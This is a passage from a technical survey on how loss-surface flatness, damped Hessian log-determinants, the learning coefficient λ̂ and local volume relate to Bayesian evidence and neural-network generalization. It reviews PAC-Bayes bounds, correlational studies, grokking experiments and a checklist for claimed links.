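Chaudhari and colleagues used a version of local entropy as the training objective in Entropy-SGD, which searches for wide valleys. For a quadratic loss centred on w₀, local entropy equals −nL_n(w₀) − C plus a constant, where C is the damped log-determinant with γ in place of α. The local volume of Scherlis and Belrose instead uses a hard tolerance and ignores the training labels. Its Gaussian is centred on the initialization mean, so it penalizes large weights, which local entropy does not.

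Sampling can also recover local entropy. Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, uses the identity that the average of nL_n at inverse temperature β is the derivative of the free energy −log Z(β) with respect to β. So λ̂ is the slope of the free energy against log β, once the loss at the minimum is subtracted. Integrating λ̂/β from β = 0 to 1 gives the whole complexity term. Scherlis and Belrose propose a similar integration as a slower but more accurate check on their volumes.

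A single estimate λ̂ multiplied by log n only roughly approximates C. For the example spectrum with γ = 1 and 10,000 examples, λ̂ log n is 87 nats and C is 77. With a million examples, λ̂ log n is 620 nats and C is 281, because the slope changes a lot between β = 1/log n and β = 1.

### The finite-sample objection

The coefficient λ is defined in the limit of zero loss tolerance, but a sampler explores weights with an average excess loss of λ̂/(nβ), which can be large. With the Pythia setting of nβ = 30, an estimate of λ̂ = 100 means that the sampled weights' loss is on average 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained model's. On average they give the correct token about 1/28 of its original probability, so they are not close to the minimum.

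More data improves the estimate, but the amount needed can be unrealistic. For a model with 1,000 parameters and the example spectrum with γ = 1, the estimate needs about 19 billion examples to come within 10 per cent of λ = 500.

The objection also applies to singular models. One example is a tanh network with one Gaussian input, one output and no biases that learns the zero function. Its output is a sum of polynomial components of odd degree. If the incoming weights are at most 1, the squared size of the degree-k component falls roughly like exp(−π√k). With n examples, only components whose squared size exceeds about 1/n affect the posterior, and each adds at most about ½ to λ̂.

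For 128 hidden units, Kurumadani's formula gives a λ of at most 5.7 at the minimum where all the weights are zero, which requires a few million examples. Setting only the outgoing weights to zero leaves 128 of the 256 directions free, which suggests a λ of 64 and a requirement of about 10²² examples, but those minima are less degenerate. For 10,000 hidden units, λ is at most 50, and the requirement is more than 10¹⁹ examples.

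One reply is that λ̂ is useful even when it differs from λ, because it measures how many directions matter at the chosen scale. For a given amount of data, that number can be more relevant than a limit that training never approaches. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature acts as a resolution setting for the loss surface. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model with all settings fixed, assuming that temperature does not distort the comparison.

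This reply supports λ̂ as a measure at a finite scale, but it does not justify using exact values of λ to interpret λ̂. One can test whether an estimate is close to λ by repeating it at several values of β with converged chains. If the estimate keeps changing with β, it has not reached the limit.

### Choosing a measure

| | Damped log-determinant C | λ̂ | Local volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Width of a quadratic bowl relative to the prior | Growth of volume with tolerance, at a finite scale | Probability of drawing similar outputs at initialization |
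| Main cost | Often 1,000 or more Hessian-vector products | Hundreds to tens of thousands of gradient steps, plus tuning | Forward passes along 100 or more directions |
| Requires a minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main error | Fails where the loss is not quadratic | Too low with short chains or a strong pull, too high with large steps | Usually far too small |

C is the best choice for estimating posterior odds between two minima if the quadratic approximation holds, because it includes the size of each curvature at the actual n. If the approximation fails, integrating λ̂ over temperatures can replace it, but this requires a separate chain for each temperature. The integral is needed because a difference in λ̂ at one temperature is not a difference in free energy.

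λ̂ is more practical for comparing checkpoints or training methods in a large network. A paper that uses it should report n, β, γ, the step size, the chain length and the average rise in loss, which shows how far the samples were from the minimum. The ranking of the checkpoints or methods should also stay the same with longer chains and a different γ. Local volume suits networks that have not reached a minimum, or questions about outputs instead of training loss. The error in estimating it is so large that a difference between two networks is convincing only if it persists under several preconditioners.

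## Checking the measure against generalization

A minimum with low free energy holds a large share of the posterior probability, but showing that the network at that minimum will do well on new data requires a separate argument or an experiment.

### A bound on test error

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the test error of a network drawn at random from a distribution Q over weights. One fixes a prior P before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every Q satisfies

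test error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))]

Both errors are averages over Q, and KL is the divergence that Hinton and van Camp used to count the bits in the weights. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 1,000 nats adds 10 percentage points to the training error. A divergence of 100,000 nats adds 100 points, which makes the bound vacuous because it allows any test error.

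To bring in curvature, Balsubramani centres a Gaussian Q on the trained weights w₀, with precision proportional to H. The prior P is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same width in every direction. If Q has precision nH and P has precision α, then with r_i = nh_i/α

KL = (α/2)‖w₀‖² + ½ Σ_i (log r_i + 1/r_i − 1)

The sum of the logarithms contains ½ log det H. Where every r_i is large, a flatter minimum therefore has a tighter bound.

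The bound in this form is usually vacuous at network scale. The quantity log r + 1/r − 1 is zero at r = 1 and positive everywhere else, so no single α can make it zero for eigenvalues of different sizes. The best α leaves a divergence of at least (d/2) log(AM/GM), where AM and GM are the arithmetic and geometric means of 1/h_i. For 1.47 million parameters and 50,000 examples, Balsubramani calculates that AM/GM must be below 1.15 for the bound to be non-vacuous. If half the eigenvalues were three times as large as the other half, the ratio would be 1.155, which is above that limit. The trained Wide-ResNet image classifiers that Balsubramani examined also had negative eigenvalues at the end of every run, so this Q is undefined for them.

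Much of the problem comes from the choice of Q. In a direction with r_i = 0.0001, Q is a hundred times wider than the prior and adds nearly 5,000 nats. Giving Q the precision nH + αI avoids this, and the divergence becomes

KL = (α/2)‖w₀‖² + C − ½ × soft rank

For the 1,000-parameter spectrum of the earlier sections, with α = 1, 10,000 examples and ‖w₀‖² = 20, this is 60 nats, which adds 6 percentage points to the bound. But the bound also includes the average training error under Q, and in flat directions Q is as wide as the prior. The quadratic approximation may fail over such distances, so one would have to sample networks from Q and measure their training error.

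Another remedy is to fit the prior to part of the data. The log(AM/GM) term vanishes if the prior's covariance is proportional to H⁻¹, but a valid bound must then be computed on data not used to fit the prior.

One can also bound the test error of a function instead of a point in weight space. Let P(f) be the total prior probability of the weights that produce the function f. For a function with no errors on n training examples, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* gives the bound (log 1/P(f) + log 1/δ)/n, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5,000 examples and P(f) = e^−500, the test error is at most about 10 per cent. The term −log P(f) resembles a free energy, but it includes every region of weight space that gives the same function, not just the surroundings of one minimum.

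### What the evidence leaves out

The chain rule of probability splits the free energy into one term per example:

F_n = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, examples 1 to i − 1)

The negative log evidence is a sum of losses, one for each training example, where a Bayesian predictor predicts each example after learning only from the earlier ones. The evidence depends on the whole learning curve, including predictions made from almost no data, whereas test error depends only on the end of the curve. Lotfi and colleagues stressed this difference in 2022.

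In a regular, correctly specified model, the expected loss on the next example is approximately

L(w*) + d/(2n)

This expression does not contain log det H, because the log-determinant levels off as n grows and so doesn't affect how much one more example raises the free energy. In the earlier comparison of two 100-parameter minima, flatness gives A an advantage of 115 nats in free energy. But with 10,000 examples, d/(2n) is 0.005 nats at both minima, so flatness gives A no advantage in expected test loss.

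Damping changes this conclusion, because the prior then limits how much the weakly determined directions can overfit. The derivative of the complexity C with respect to log n is half the soft rank, so the soft rank takes the place of d. Complexity and soft rank can still rank minima differently. Suppose one minimum has ten directions with nh_i/α = 10,000 and another has thirty with nh_i/α = 1, and all other directions are flat. The first has a complexity of 46.1 nats and a soft rank of 10, while the second has a complexity of 10.4 nats and a soft rank of 15. The second minimum ranks better by free energy, but the first should have the smaller gap between training and test loss.

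The evidence can also change without a change in the predictions. Making the prior ten times wider adds about 2.3 nats to the free energy for every well-determined parameter, but it hardly moves the trained weights.

### Early correlational tests

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues argued from PAC-Bayes theory in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) that sharpness alone cannot ensure generalization and has to be combined with the size of the weights. The 2018 experiments by Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, described earlier, suggested the same.

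Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They then computed over 40 measures for these networks. They trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached a set value, which kept differences in fit to the training data from explaining the results.

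Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if the networks rank in the same order by the measure and by the generalization gap, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They noticed that a measure can score well just by tracking depth. One that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362 in their experiments. So they also computed a "granulated" coefficient, which compares networks that differ in only one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth measure scores only 0.11 on this test.

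Measures based on sharpness did best overall, while a well-known measure, the product of the layers' spectral norms, had a strong negative correlation. Two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights had granulated scores of 0.360 and 0.398, and removing the weight size hardly changed the scores. Without ties, a measure with a score of 0.398 puts about 70 per cent of the pairs in the right order. Both measures use the effect of perturbing the weights, so their scores do not directly test the log-determinant.

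*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) found that the correlation between flatness and generalization depends on the optimizer. The experiments added wrongly labelled examples to the training set to produce networks that fitted the same training data but generalized differently. Flatness correlated loosely with test accuracy for networks trained with ordinary SGD, but the correlation could break down with Adam or Entropy-SGD. It weakened less for a ResNet-50. The prior probability P(f), estimated from a Gaussian process, remained correlated with test accuracy under every optimizer tested.

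The same paper followed one network for 1,000 epochs after it had reached zero training error. Sharpness kept falling because the cross-entropy loss was still shrinking, while P(f) stayed constant. Two networks that compute the same classification can therefore differ in flatness only because one trained for longer. The main comparison is weaker because it uses wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues had warned that varying the share of random labels changes the data set artificially, so the conclusions may not carry over to ordinary training.

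### The soft rank and the generalization gap

Shoham and colleagues derive conditions under which the soft rank predicts the gap between training and test loss. The network must be calibrated, so that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels among examples with the same outputs. Its errors and its confidence must also be uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of the outputs. Then, as n grows,

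n × expected gap ≤ soft rank

and the two sides are nearly equal if weight decay is weak. With a soft rank of 55 and 10,000 examples, the predicted gap is 0.0055 nats per example. The proof relies on large-sample theory, so it assumes far more data per parameter than most neural networks have.

If the network is not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by the ratio of the squared error of the predicted probabilities to the squared error expected if those probabilities were correct. Suppose a two-class network always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99, is right on every training example and is wrong on 10 per cent of test examples. The ratio is 0.01 on the training set and 9.9 on the test set. The gap is therefore about ten times as large as the soft rank alone predicts, and this cannot be detected from the training data.

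Shoham and colleagues tested several measures on three small architectures and three image data sets, with 5,000 to 20,000 training examples and varying weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They computed the measures from training data and report Kendall coefficients with the gap:

| Measure | Full Fisher matrix | KFAC | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Complexity C | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
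| Trace | 0.28 | | |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | | |

This is the best correlational evidence for the damped log-determinant, and it also shows how misleading the trace and the largest eigenvalue can be as substitutes. The test may favor C and the soft rank, however, because they contain the weight-decay coefficient and so respond directly when an experimenter changes weight decay. The trace and the largest eigenvalue do not contain it. The test also uses ordinary correlation coefficients rather than the granulated ones that Jiang and colleagues introduced to expose such effects.

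Jia and Su's networks had very similar training losses, which removes one important confounder from their results with the undamped Fisher log-determinant, described earlier. In the ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues, networks with lower λ̂ had higher test accuracy, but each comparison varied a single training setting, which could have changed both quantities without any causal link between them.

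Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. They keep sharpness and complexity as two separate numbers, look only at pairs of networks in which one is lower on both, and count how often that network has the larger generalization gap. They tried four sharpness measures with four complexity measures, and scaled the curvature by the size of the weights so that rescaling a layer does not change the sharpness values.

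Some of the 16 combinations explained the generalization gap well across many architectures, optimizers and data sets, but a few settings remained unexplained. Sharpness measured with larger perturbations often did much better than the Hessian at a point. The perturbation size usually mattered far more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. Cheng and colleagues did not include a log-determinant, but their result is a reason for caution about any measure that uses only second derivatives at the minimum.

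### When the optimizer or the data set changes

Balsubramani trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and optimizers. Raising the batch size from 128 to 8,192 gave sharper minima and a wider generalization gap, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. Across optimizers the relation reversed. The Lion optimizer reached the flattest minima, fitted the training set most closely and had the widest gap. These comparisons measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue. The PAC-Bayes divergence was also related to the gap in the wrong direction, with a rank correlation of −0.50 over 12 trained networks where the theory predicts a positive value.

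Rescaling the weights without changing the function changed the Hessian measures by as much as they differed between optimizers. Balsubramani also tried a measure of curvature in function space, which rescaling does not affect. On a ResNet-20, this measure had the predicted correlation at batch size 32 and the opposite one at 8,192, where the networks were still far from fitting their training data. Comparisons therefore need matched training losses even when the measure is invariant to rescaling.

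Changing the amount of data can also reverse the relation. Fan and colleagues trained networks on larger and smaller parts of the same data set, then measured the volume around each minimum on the loss surface of the smaller part. A network trained on 60 MNIST images reached a test accuracy of 67.5 per cent, against 97.7 per cent for one trained on all 60,000. Yet the network trained on 60 images had the larger volume on the loss surface of those images. The typical and smallest distances to the edge of the low-loss region mostly gave the same ranking, so the result probably does not come from a few unusual directions.

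Adding wrongly labelled examples also led to smaller volumes, but these smaller minima generalized worse. On a fixed data set, smaller batches gave larger volumes and better accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that reduces the highest loss within a chosen distance of the current weights. Flatness can thus help rank the minima that different training methods reach on the same data, even though some much better minima are sharper on those data.

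This is consistent with the Bayesian argument. Given 60 images, most of the posterior probability can lie on mediocre networks, because 60 images are too few to identify the better ones. With more data, the volumes of the mediocre minima shrink sharply. In these MNIST networks, the largest distance from the minimum that training finds to the edge around it scales as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces it to about 28 per cent of its original value.

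### Changing flatness directly

Correlations cannot establish whether flatness causes generalization, so one has to change flatness and measure the effect. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, did this for grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. Harwani trained small transformers with one or two layers to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs and either SAM, weight decay, both or neither. A run counted as generalizing once its training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99 per cent.

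None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, whereas 99 per cent of the 200 runs with weight decay did, with or without SAM. For the one-layer transformer and addition modulo 97, the averages were:

| Training method | Runs that generalized | Final validation accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 |
| SAM only, radius 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34% | 0.00001 |
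| Weight decay only | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 |
| Both, radius 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.73 |

The networks that were flattest by largest eigenvalue had memorized their data. However, adding SAM to weight decay did speed up generalization. In the best case (last row), the transition came after about 2,800 epochs, compared with 11,200 with weight decay alone, a fourfold speed-up. The best speed-ups for two-layer transformers were 2.0 times and 1.6 times. Each SAM step requires two gradient calculations, so in terms of computation the fourfold speed-up is about twofold, and the two-layer transformers have no speed-up.

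The experiment is strong evidence that a small largest eigenvalue is not enough for generalization, but weaker evidence against the free energy. Without weight decay, a network that has memorized its data can keep scaling up its outputs, which lowers both the loss and its curvature. This may account for some of the flatness under SAM, but Harwani does not tabulate the training losses needed to check. The ratio of the reported eigenvalues to their weight-normalized versions gives a squared weight length of about 5,500 for the SAM-only networks in the table and 1,000 for those trained with both methods. A Gaussian prior would therefore favour the networks that generalize.

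Harwani also constructs two ReLU networks that fit the same data and have the same Hessian trace. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one hidden unit for each training example, while the generalizing network has one for each pattern of the relevant inputs. Harwani concludes that flatness cannot distinguish between them, but this holds only for the trace. With 20 inputs, 1,000 random examples, hidden units of scale 1 and α = 1, the other measures come out approximately as follows:

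| Quantity | Memorizing network | Generalizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 22 | 22 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.022 | 1 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 1,000 | 76 |
| Complexity C | 1,568 nats | 213 nats |
| Soft rank | 957 | 76 |
| Squared length of the weights | 382,000 | 16 |

The memorizing network scores better on the largest eigenvalue, but the generalizing network scores much better on the complexity C and the soft rank because it concentrates the same total curvature in far fewer directions. Unused units with zero weights are added to the generalizing network so that both networks have the same width.

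Harwani explains the speed-up by the stability of the memorizing solution. Near a minimum with largest curvature ℓ, gradient descent with step size η is stable if ηℓ is below 2. In a quadratic approximation, SAM is stable only if ηℓ(1 + γℓ) is below 2, where γ grows with the SAM radius. If η and γ are both 0.1, gradient descent stays at a minimum with curvature up to 20, but SAM leaves it once the curvature exceeds 10. In the constructed network, shrinking the hidden units far enough makes the memorizing solution sharper. Weight decay can therefore make the solution sharp enough that SAM leaves it while gradient descent stays.

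### Three measurements of grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explains grokking as a move from a minimum with a high learning coefficient to one with a lower coefficient. Its main experiment trained a two-layer network with squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated learning coefficient λ̂, computed from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. The trace of the Hessian followed λ̂ until the transition ended, then rose while λ̂ kept falling.

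The timing is suggestive, but the experiment did not manipulate λ, and the paper's formulas do not clearly predict its fall. For the network's 1,024 hidden units, they give a λ of at most about 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing one. The first figure is calculated with the first layer frozen, so the two figures cover different sets of free parameters. The formulas guarantee the generalizing solution a lower λ only if it effectively uses fewer than about 35 distinct units.

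Fan and colleagues measured volume instead. In their one-hidden-layer networks for addition modulo 97, volume shrank steadily through the transition while test accuracy rose. This need not conflict with a falling λ, because the volume at a single tolerance depends on the curvature as well as on λ. The two papers also trained different networks, and neither measured both quantities.

To support the view that flatness may be necessary for generalization, Taleghani and colleagues cite another experiment on grokking, in which penalizing relative flatness during training delayed generalization. Harwani disputes this, partly because relative flatness changes with a classifier's confidence. The delay also doesn't prove that flatness is necessary, since the penalty could interfere with training in other ways. Wang and Murfet's reweighting experiment, which targeted λ itself, has the same weakness.

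### Simple for the model, or simple

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the study by Mingard and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that low complexity does not explain why networks do well on real data, because a function can have low complexity for a particular model without being simple in any ordinary sense.

For example, in the earlier model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), the random lookup table f₂ has a lower λ than the identity f₁, even though the lookup table takes longer to describe. With 10,000 examples, the λ log n term is 0.6 nats for the lookup table and 4.6 nats for the identity.

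Lau and colleagues accept this consequence and reply that λ is meant to measure complexity only relative to a model. In Bayesian learning, a low λ still means fast learning when the function being measured generated the data, and this also holds for the lookup table.

The reply defends λ as a measure but leaves Skalse's question open. Explaining generalization also requires evidence that the functions that are simple for a network resemble those that occur in the world. Mingard and colleagues provide some evidence for image classification, where simple functions occupied most of the parameter space. The grokking experiment of Fan and colleagues shows that a network can become simpler in one sense but not in another. They cite work in which the description length of such networks falls during grokking, although the volume around the minimum shrinks.

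### A checklist for a claimed link

A paper that claims a link between flatness and generalization should meet five conditions:

1. The networks have the same training loss, not just the same training accuracy. Otherwise the measure may reflect confidence or the length of training.
2. Rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves the measure unchanged. If the measure includes a prior, as C does, the paper should state the prior, keep it fixed and report the sizes of the weights.
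3. The paper states its eigenvalue cut-off, damping or perturbation size, and the ranking survives reasonable changes to it.
4. The experiments vary several training settings, including the optimizer and the amount of data, and report the correlation within each setting as well as the overall figure.
5. An intervention changes the measure and improves test error while the training loss and the size of the weights stay the same. A faster transition, as in Harwani's experiment, is a different outcome from a better final network.
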